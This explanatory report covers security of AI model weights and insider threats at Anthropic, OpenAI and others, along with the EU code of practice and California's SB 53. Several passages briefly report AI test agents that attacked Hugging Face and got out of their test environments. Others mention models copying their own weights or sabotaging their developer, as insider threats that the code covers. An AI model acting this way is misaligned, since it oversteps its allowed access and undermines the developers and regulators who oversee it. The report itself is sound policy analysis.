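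Anthropic's justification, as Greenblatt reports it, was that theft contributes little to the danger of amateurs making weapons. A second ASL-3 threshold concerned models that could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic, and the company said this risk did not depend on theft either. Greenblatt had some sympathy with the first claim but rejected the second. He argued that such a model could speed up AI research considerably, which would give less careful developers or hostile states a strong reason to steal it.

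The timing made Greenblatt suspect that Anthropic had been violating the earlier wording, though he conceded that it might have complied by other means, such as temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. No public evidence settles whether it complied. Greenblatt did not think that weaker security for Opus 4 was very dangerous in itself, and he considered other companies' security commitments worse.

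Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying in the same thread, defended late changes in principle. He argued that a company learns more about a risk as the risk gets closer, so it may honestly conclude that a lower standard is enough. He admitted that outsiders can hardly tell whether a company lowered its standard for that reason or for convenience, and suggested a period for public comment before a change takes effect. This would have been a small burden on Anthropic in this case. If the revision really was minor, the company could have explained it a month earlier or released the model a few weeks later.

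### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

Anthropic doesn't run Claude only on its own machines. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer the model from their data centres, so copies of the weights have to be there. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued that this put Anthropic in breach of its promise. The reasoning of Habryka, in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, has four steps:

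1. The standard covers corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for those of Anthropic's partners.
2. The weights are in many ordinary data centres belonging to three of the world's largest companies, and Google, at least, competes with Anthropic directly.
3. With a senior executive's backing, an espionage team at one of these companies could get physical access to the machines and alter the records of who had been there.
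4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could read the weights from a machine's memory.

Habryka thought such a theft unlikely, with about a 6 percent chance that one of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. The entrepreneur Max Hodak put the chance near zero, because a company that was caught would lose far more than it could gain and its executives might go to prison. Habryka replied that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests for a smaller gain. He added that Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attackers, whether or not they were likely to try.

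Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in cloud environments as it did everywhere else, and had made no exceptions. That matches the 2025 report, which requires partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders. When Habryka asked whether this meant that even a cloud provider's executives could not extract the weights, Clinton referred him to the revision of 14 May. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said that the revision put that scenario out of scope. On this reading, Anthropic applies the controls in the cloud but doesn't promise that they would stop the cloud provider itself.

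Karnofsky and Habryka then disagreed about who counts as an "insider". Karnofsky cited CISA's broad definition, under which a cloud provider's technicians can be insiders. Habryka's reading fits the text of the policy better, because the policy lists "internal employees" and deals with partners' environments separately. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he had meant people with authorised access to the weights, and that he did not believe thousands of people at the partners had such access. He added that he didn't know why the footnote referred to access to "systems" instead.

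Habryka noticed that, on Karnofsky's narrower reading, data-centre managers without permission to open the weights are not sophisticated insiders, so the standard covers them and Anthropic has to be able to stop them. Karnofsky guessed that they would find it quite hard to steal the weights but was not confident. Another participant said that Amazon's servers give no employee, however senior, a way to read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had confirmed this. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have often found ways around such designs.

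This technical question matters more than the definition. RAND recommends confidential computing, which is meant to address it. The definition would have been easy to fix. Habryka suggested an explicit exception for major computing providers, a different word for the excluded group or, at the least, a clear definition of "insider". Karnofsky said he would press for a clarification or revision in the next version.

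### After the rewrite of February 2026

That version came out on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a voluntary framework in its announcement. Karnofsky led the rewrite. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund show how the policy separates what Anthropic promises from what it only recommends or hopes to achieve.

Whatever its competitors do, Anthropic still promises at least ASL-3 protection, including security, for models that cross its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It also promises to make a serious effort to match any competitor whose measures are more effective, if the cost is comparable.

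Anthropic's earlier policy provided for a stricter ASL-4 security standard for more capable models. The new policy instead recommends that all developers reach RAND's SL4, which is meant to protect against states, but does not commit Anthropic to reaching it alone. Anthropic also dropped language implying that it would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low. It argues that a developer that pauses while others continue loses its influence on safety. Williams and Freund accept much of this reasoning and prefer an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep. They also note that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors did not match them.

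The change matters most for models that can do AI research. Anthropic has dropped the threshold for models that could replace a junior researcher, and the new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. For a model that reaches it, Anthropic commits only to pursue the relevant goals set out in a separate document. Such a model would probably fall under ASL-3 because of its capabilities in biology, but ASL-3 doesn't cover attacks by the states that would most want to steal it.

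The separate document is Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, whose goals the company calls ambitious but not "hard commitments". One was to launch "moonshot" research into unprecedented levels of security. Anthropic marked it as completed on 2 April 2026, after choosing two projects and starting work on them, so its completion does not yet mean stronger defences. Another goal concerns the insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out. Blockchain News reports that Anthropic wants to keep comprehensive records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for insider threats. Anthropic's *Previous goals* also lists world-class internal red-teaming as completed on 6 October, but that goal concerned misuse of the models, not theft.

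Anthropic still does most of the checking itself. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the danger from its models as a whole, while its system cards each cover one new release. The first report, from February 2026, has a section on notable security controls. Under the February policy, an outside reviewer has to examine a report only if it concerns an extremely capable model and Anthropic has removed significant parts from the public version. Another outside party checks every year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but this check does not test whether anyone could steal the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps the division into recommendations, roadmap and Risk Reports.

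Outsiders can check a deadline much more easily than a security control. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a critic's post, argues from public dates that the company probably missed a 30-day limit for reporting on a model it was using internally. Nobody could make a similar argument from public information about the rate at which data leaves its servers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) found that developers' published documents describe access controls in some detail but don't say who decides the rules those controls enforce.

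Employees can check more of the roadmap than the public can, because Anthropic gives all full-time staff a version without the redactions it makes to keep details from attackers. This means a dishonest employee can read those details, but hundreds of honest employees also see them and may notice if the roadmap is wrong.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also ties security to dangerous abilities, which it grades as High or Critical. For a High model, it calls for controls such as restricted access, layered defences, monitoring and independent audits. Unlike Anthropic's policy, it doesn't divide attackers into covered and excluded groups, so it's unclear whether OpenAI claims to stop a researcher who has access to the weights. For a Critical model, OpenAI said it would halt development until it had specified adequate protections, which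 went further than Anthropic's present policy. An internal group of senior staff advises on whether the protections are sufficient, and the company's leadership decides.

Google DeepMind refers to RAND's levels directly, which makes its framework easier to compare with other companies' promises than ASL-3 is. In February 2025 its Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly SL2 for models that could help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. For weapons, this is weaker than ASL-3, because RAND did not design SL2 to stop insiders, while ASL-3 covers employees without access to the weights. Google DeepMind presented these levels as recommendations for the industry as a whole, a year before Anthropic did the same with SL4.

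*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, scored the published policies of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Security against theft is one part of treatment. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 percent.

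Stelling and colleagues scored documents by looking for commitments in the text. They did not test whether a company kept its commitments or whether the measures worked, and they acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement. A developer with excellent security but a vague policy would score badly. Aviation is also a severe comparison for an industry whose first such policy appeared in 2023. Still, the low scores fit the case of ASL-3, where two people who had read the policy closely, one of them a senior member of Anthropic's staff, disagreed about whom it covered.

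## The security departments of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic divide security among several teams. Engineers protect the computers and networks, a corporate security team looks after offices and people, and investigators look for insiders. Both companies strengthened security in 2026 and moved engineers from other departments to help. By then, OpenAI employees had been warning their leaders for years that the company's defences were weak. Investigators have power over their colleagues. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after an internal investigation, and the researchers say the company was punishing them for speaking openly.

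### Who does the work and who decides

A chief information security officer (CISO) is responsible for the security of a company's computers, networks and data. Dane Stuckey has been OpenAI's CISO since October 2024, according to the Reuters investigation carried by NDTV. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became OpenAI's global head of corporate security in August 2025. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA.

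Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy CISO in 2025, defended the company's cloud security against Oliver Habryka's criticism. A recruiting guide for Anthropic's security engineers lists separate teams for applications, infrastructure, hardware, and the accounts of staff and AI agents. Another team handles incidents, investigations and intelligence for attacks by outsiders and insiders. The guide is not on Anthropic's website, so it is less reliable than the company's job advertisements.

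In its job advertisement, Anthropic expects its insider-risk investigators to interview employees, analyse computer logs, watch for outsiders who target staff, and work with the legal, personnel and IT departments. The post pays $245,000 to $305,000, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. In January 2024, OpenAI was looking for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience, according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*. It is now seeking a senior global security investigator with eight years' experience and a US government security clearance. That post pays $230,400 to $500,000 plus shares, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu.

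Threat-intelligence staff study potential attackers. At Anthropic they follow hacking groups that target AI developers and cloud servers, turn what they learn into detection rules, and exchange information with other companies and governments. According to *Help wanted* in The Straits Times, Anthropic's advertisement for such a post described the company as "one of the most interesting targets in the world".

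Above these teams, OpenAI's board has a safety and security committee. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the National Security Agency (NSA), joined the board and the committee in June 2024. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in August 2025. Its members include former senator Roy Blunt, former CIA deputy director David Cohen and former NSA cybersecurity director Dave Luber. The council can only advise Anthropic, whereas OpenAI's committee is part of a board that can overrule or replace the chief executive.

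Security staff also need someone who can make other departments change their plans. At OpenAI, Thibault Sottiaux, an executive who oversees product development, recently took charge of securing the company's internal systems. He can reassign engineers, which a CISO usually can't, but he also has products to deliver. Anthropic says its security team directed a company-wide effort, starting in April 2026, that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. That arrangement gives the security team more formal authority, but the team still needs the chief executive's support whenever a delay becomes expensive.

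### An insider-risk programme, step by step

**Vetting** begins before hiring, with checks of the applicant's identity, employment history and references. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that people have applied under false identities. Huxiu reports that the security chief of Verkada, which sells security cameras, recommends that companies involved in national security also look into applicants' finances and social media, use lie detectors if necessary, and repeat the financial checks after hiring. Gekker and colleagues list vetting designed for AI developers among their priorities. Private employers normally can't check applicants against secret intelligence, as governments can.

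Vetting also becomes out of date. Aviv Nahum, whose start-up Above Security sells software for detecting insider risks, says that companies traditionally verify an employee's identity and then trust what the employee does, so they miss threats that develop later. Linwei Ding, for example, had worked at Google for three years before his first upload.

**Access by need**, or least privilege, means giving employees only the access their jobs require and removing it when their jobs change. Removing access is tedious, and companies often neglect it. Jasmine Wang, one of the dismissed researchers, says she asked OpenAI to remove her access to an executive's email almost a year before she opened a sensitive message by mistake.

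**Monitoring** relies mainly on three kinds of software: data loss prevention, security information and event management (SIEM), and user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA). SIEM software collects security logs from the whole company in one place. UEBA software learns how each account normally behaves and reports departures, such as a user's sudden interest in another team's documents.

Companies also ask staff to report approaches from strangers. In training sessions that Mint describes, OpenAI told employees about a spy who took a child to a San Francisco playground to befriend a parent who worked at the company. OpenAI advises staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. The training costs little and helps honest staff recognise a recruiter, but it does not hinder a malicious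 employee.

**Triage** means sorting the alerts. Most have an innocent explanation, such as a new project, a business trip or a broken script, and an analyst can often find it without speaking to the employee. Anthropic lists triage in a job advertisement for its insider-risk investigators.

**Investigation** starts when no innocent explanation turns up. The investigators preserve the logs, examine the employee's company devices, and usually interview the employee last, because an earlier interview could prompt the employee to destroy evidence. Lawyers and personnel staff take part because a mistake can ruin a career and lead to a lawsuit.

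If the suspicion proves correct, the company **dismisses the person or refers the case to the police**. An employer can dismiss somebody for breaking its own rules, but the police need a suspected crime. Google referred Ding's case to the FBI. ByteDance dismissed its intern and later sued him. Companies may prefer a quiet dismissal because a trial makes their weaknesses public, but then the next employer doesn't find out what the person did.

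### Why most alarms are false

Triage matters because hostile insiders are rare. In a company with 5,000 employees, five of them hostile, a detector that catches 90 percent of hostile employees and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones would flag about 50 honest employees and four or five hostile ones.

| | Hostile | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 4.5 | 50 | 54.5 |
| **Not flagged** | 0.5 | 4,945 | 4,945.5 |
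| **All staff** | 5 | 4,995 | 5,000 |

The detector therefore produces about 50 false alarms for 4 or 5 true ones. If h is the share of hostile employees, s the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of honest employees it wrongly flags, the probability that a flagged employee is hostile is

P = sh / (sh + f(1 − h)).

With h = 0.001, s = 0.9 and f = 0.01, this is about 8 percent, so roughly eleven out of twelve flagged employees are innocent, even though the detector seems accurate.

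Catching more of the hostile employees would hardly raise P. A detector that caught all five would still produce 50 false alarms, and P would rise only to 9 percent. Cutting the false alarms to one in 1,000 honest employees would raise P to 47 percent. But a company usually cuts false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, so the detector also misses more hostile employees.

A second check, such as a search of badge records, can help more. If it had the same error rates as the first and their mistakes were unrelated, about four hostile employees and at most one honest employee would fail both checks, and P would be 89 percent. But mistakes are often related. An engineer visiting family in Asia may log in from an unusual place, at unusual hours, and download files to work on during the flight, setting off three alarms for one innocent reason.

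The number of false alarms also depends on how often the detector runs and how many people it covers. A monthly run with the same error rate would give about 600 false alarms a year, some of them about the same people. If the company runs it only on the 100 people who can reach the model weights, it can expect one false alarm per run. Least privilege therefore limits the damage and also gives investigators fewer people to watch.

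These rates are only an illustration, and neither company publishes its own. Nobody knows how many hostile employees there are either. Randy Watt, whose consulting firm SRW assesses companies' security, told the Wall Street Journal after the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". This is a guess, and his firm benefits when companies believe it. The arithmetic still holds for a wide range of figures, so a company should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate and never as a reason to dismiss someone.

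### Years of warnings at OpenAI

Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some OpenAI employees were worried about security before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The employees took their concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security. They believed that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology relatively easily.

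The sources also said that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, where an intruder might find it. They said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the closed environments in which researchers test new models. Researchers often modified those tools, and nobody consistently checked the changes. The Hugging Face attack began in such a test environment, though the sources don't claim that an unchecked change caused it.

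Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo, which described OpenAI as China's leading AI lab, is the best-known of these warnings. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, attributed the problem to competition, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

OpenAI replied that it is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. A spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, said that its recent actions "show that program doing its job". The company also said it had restricted access to sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly. This answers the complaint about current practice better than the one about the past, because OpenAI did not deny that the reviews were once missing. The sources are anonymous, and former employees may have grievances, but Hacktron's break-in, which reached the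 shared repository through a few employees' accounts, supports their main point.

### The changes of 2026

In August, Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. OpenAI has not said how many engineers that is.

Anthropic had started in April. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to normal work, and most had done so by early summer. The company reduced the number of accounts, human and automated, with permanent access to systems that hold model weights or customers' data. It also set its computing clusters to block any outgoing connection without a specific exception. Cathedral still got into Anthropic's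 business software that autumn.

Anthropic went further at the end of November, when it postponed the main training of its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic insights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. He didn't say how many were serious, so it is hard to judge the danger from that number. The six-week delay is stronger evidence that Anthropic takes the problem seriously, because it gives competitors time to catch up.

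OpenAI announced its next "security sprint" in early November, after Reuters had asked it about the staff warnings. According to the announcement, reproduced by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, Cathedral's researchers will use OpenAI's models to test the company's defences. OpenAI also more than quadrupled its bug-bounty rewards for critical findings. Exceptional findings can now earn up to $172,000 with bonuses. The maximum had been $100,000 since March 2025 and $20,000 before that, according to OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI*. Larger rewards attract better researchers, but only to the systems the programme covers, and Hacktron got in through a forum that the programme excluded.

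OpenAI has also closed off some areas of its offices with turnstiles and what the Financial Times calls "tented spaces", and has separated private meeting rooms from those where staff receive visitors. These changes make it easier to notice an employee who wanders into the wrong area.

Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks hiring, counted 33 insider-threat vacancies at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024. The number at OpenAI rose from 9 in 2025 to 22 in 2026. Huxiu relays these figures, which count vacancies rather than hires. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, says that demand exceeds the supply of people with relevant experience. Part of the growth in vacancies reflects the growth of the companies themselves. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about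 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as a few months earlier. RAND's rule for SL3 would require a company of that size to have a security department of 115 people.

### Three dismissals and the fear of speaking up

On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security investigators questioned three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries Wall Street Journal reporting, says some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt.

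Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, denies giving The Information any confidential information. The researchers deny sharing company secrets with outsiders. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, and Korbak was officially part of the team working with the outside investigators. They say the company never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

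OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described. The leaders declined to give details because they regard employment matters as private.

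Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more about its models, but the public evidence is fairly weak. Using Signal was against company practice, but Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic precaution throughout Silicon Valley. If many honest employees use them, they are a poor sign of guilt. Wang says OpenAI cited repeated access to an executive's email when it dismissed her, but a spokeswoman later said the access itself was not the problem.

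The effect on other staff is the same whoever is right, because colleagues can't see the evidence either. The three wrote in an open letter, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Such fear would also harm security, because employees are often the first to notice a shared password or an open repository, and they may keep quiet if they think a complaint will lead investigators to examine their own phones.

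In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He had warned the board about Chinese spies before his dismissal, but that doesn't show that the warning caused it. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind called for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators. They accepted the need to protect trade secrets, according to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*.

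A company can keep secrets and still let staff talk to outside safety researchers if it writes down what they may share. In October Anthropic gave staff of METR, which tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It told its own employees to share information with the METR staff, except for certain categories, including the design of its models. An employee can follow that rule, and an investigator can check whether they did. A company could also require someone outside the security department to approve any investigation of an employee who has recently raised a concern. This would take a little time and would also protect the investigators from suspicion.

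### The burden on foreign-born staff

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, and much of the world's leading AI talent comes from China. Several officials in the Trump administration have said that employing Chinese nationals is a security weakness and alleged that some pass secrets to Beijing. Ding's conviction and Alfozan's arrest make their argument easy to believe.

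National origin is a bad basis for choosing whom to investigate. If 1,000 of the 5,000 employees in the earlier example came from one country, and all five hostile employees were among them, 99.5 percent of that group would still be honest. Investigators who watched only that group would also miss people such as Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee and US citizen, who received 42 months in prison for spying for Saudi Arabia. American law generally forbids employers to treat staff worse because of their national origin, with an exception for some jobs that require a security clearance.

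Software can put the same burden on foreign-born staff even if it doesn't use nationality. People with relatives abroad travel more, send money overseas and talk to foreigners, and the software may flag each of these as suspicious. The investigators who judge the alarms may also have little in common with these staff, since OpenAI wants its senior investigator to hold a clearance, which normally requires US citizenship. A company can check for this problem by comparing how often it wrongly flags different groups of staff. If the rates differ widely, it should change the rules that trigger the alarms.

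Some foreign-born employees face a particular risk because a government can threaten their families in their home country. They need someone they can tell about a threat without risking their job or visa. An employee who expects to become a suspect is more likely to give in to the threat and say nothing.

### Executives and the rules

Executives know more secrets than most employees and can demand exceptions from the rules. This risk became a public issue in November 2026, when the board of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced an independent investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence operation had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. He resigned four days later, on 12 November. He had admitted being unfaithful to his wife, but Nvidia gave no specific reason for his departure.

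The board said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised confidential information or national security. No public finding confirms that a spy got close to Huang, and China rejects the espionage claim, according to Outlook India's *Colette Kress Takes The Nvidia Helm As Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Scandal*, which draws on the Associated Press. The case still shows what a security department has to deal with when the person who may be at risk is also the head of the company.

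Kathy Lavinder, who recruits security staff, said in The Straits Times that "security teams don't have a veto." Aernout Reijmer, the former security chief of the chip-equipment maker ASML, estimates that 90 percent of companies ignore the risk of a spy getting close to an executive, partly because it sounds like a James Bond film. Physical protection is easier to agree on. Nvidia spent almost $4 million on protecting Huang in its 2026 financial year, according to Huxiu, but bodyguards don't assess the people he chooses to meet.

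A security chief who reports only to the chief executive is badly placed to investigate that person. Companies usually address this by giving the security chief direct access to independent directors, who can hire outside lawyers, as Nvidia's directors did. OpenAI's safety and security committee could serve this purpose, but the company has not said whether Stuckey or Mahairas can go to it without the chief executive's consent. For everyday access, a company can apply the same rule to everyone. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses the Superintelligence Lab.

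## The EU code of practice and American state laws: security as a legal duty

OpenAI and Anthropic chose how strict to make their security, but the law now limits that choice. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models from theft. California has required large developers to publish their security practices since January 2026, and a similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027. The EU's code of practice specifies attackers that a developer must prepare for, while the Californian law lets each developer decide which attackers to prepare for and then requires it to follow the practices it has published.

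### The duty in the AI Act and the code that explains it

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models so capable that a failure could affect the whole EU market. A model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the Act doesn't define "adequate".

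Independent experts wrote a code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) to fill this gap, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapter on security, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires each company that signs to set a security goal that states which attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects.

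The code describes the outsiders as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. This closely matches RAND's third class of attacker, so the minimum security it requires is close to SL3. A company has to plan for attacks by intelligence services only if it expects them, but a leading developer would find it hard to claim that it expects none.

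The code's definition of insider threats is unusually broad. It covers senior managers, disgruntled employees, spies who get themselves hired, and accidental leaks. It also covers AI models that copy their own weights or sabotage the company.

Anthropic has signed the code, but its ASL-3 standard excludes from its scope employees who can get access to systems that process the weights. The code lists a senior member of the research team as an example of an insider threat, and such a person may well have that access. Unless Anthropic has reported a broader security goal to the EU than the one in its public standard, the exclusion is hard to reconcile with the code.

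The code lists four measures specifically against insiders:

- background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unpublished weights, or might reasonably gain that access
- training in how to recognise and report insider threats
- sandboxes (closed environments) that make it harder for a model to copy itself out
- checks of training data for signs of tampering

Other parts of the code require a register of every copy of the weights, alerts when somebody copies them to an unmanaged device, and a review at least every six months of who needs access. The company must also periodically test its employees' integrity.

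These measures would have done little in several of the known cases. A background check would probably have cleared Linwei Ding when Google hired him. ByteDance accused its intern of altering training code, which checks on training data would not reveal. The list also omits two-party authorisation. Almost all the detailed measures, like RAND's levels for weights, leave designs and conversations exposed.

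A company may replace a listed measure with another that serves the same purpose, and may introduce measures in stages as its model becomes more capable. The security commitment ends when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This exemption is reasonable, because a thief would gain little from the weaker model. But the code doesn't explain how to compare models with different strengths, and a model that is weaker overall may still be better at biology.

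### What a company has to report, and to whom

Before releasing a model, a signatory gives a report to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. The report describes the security goal and explains how the company's defences meet it, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's. The company may remove sensitive details from the summary it publishes, but it must give the AI Office the full text unless national security law forbids it.

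The company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the weights. It then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The five days start when the company learns of its model's involvement, so an unnoticed theft triggers no deadline. OpenAI established on 20 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so its report would have been due by 25 July under this rule.

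The code also accepts, for example, a division of responsibility in which one executive manages the risks and another, who doesn't run research or products, monitors how well the first does so. Thibault Sottiaux oversees both product development and the security of internal systems at OpenAI, so he could fill only the first role.

### Who signed, and what signing changes

The code is voluntary, but the AI Act binds every developer that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. Developers that don't sign must show compliance another way, which the Commission says will involve more paperwork and less legal certainty.

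The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign and that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

Meta avoids promising particular security measures by refusing to sign the code, but it still has to persuade the AI Office that its security is adequate, and it has no agreed list of measures to cite.

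### The Commission starts asking questions

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The European Commission sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but this must be wrong, because the press had reported the requests three days earlier. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the security questions were mainly about how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give to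 outside testers and how they monitor a model after its release.

A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or order specific measures. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that the Commission can fine a company for inadequate security, up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In that interview, published on 9 October, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients for the first time and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests.

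Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the attacks by test agents. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that specialists therefore think it does not apply to these incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

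Under the official's reading, the Commission could act after an escape but would have a weak basis for requiring barriers in advance, because the Act would not apply until the barriers had failed. The code is better on this point because signatories are expected to protect a model throughout its life. A court may eventually have to decide whether the Act itself requires the same.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the number of incidents, the models involved and which incidents took place in Europe. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as required, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If she is right, requiring companies to report incidents is of limited use unless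 they must also monitor their agents.

The Commission's requests were not yet an investigation, although Punto Informatico calls them one. By mid-October the Commission had found no violation and imposed no penalty. In November Virkkunen was still saying that investigations could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The AI Office has meanwhile opened a channel for whistleblowers, which gives it a source of information besides the companies' own reports.

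### California: publish a plan and follow it

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover, among other topics, how the company protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

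That phrase covers both sabotage and theft, whether by employees or hackers. However, it only requires the company to describe its protection. It sets no minimum level of protection, doesn't specify a class of attacker, and doesn't cover algorithmic insights or private conversations.

ARI's advocacy paper *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company could comply by stating that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. It could also drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. The criticism is correct about the text, but such a statement would embarrass a leading developer in front of customers and investors. The law also forbids false statements about whether a company is following its framework, and requires the company to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.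 If SB 53 had been in force in May 2025, and the change to Anthropic's ASL-3 standard counted as material, Anthropic would have had to explain it publicly, though it could have done so after releasing the model.

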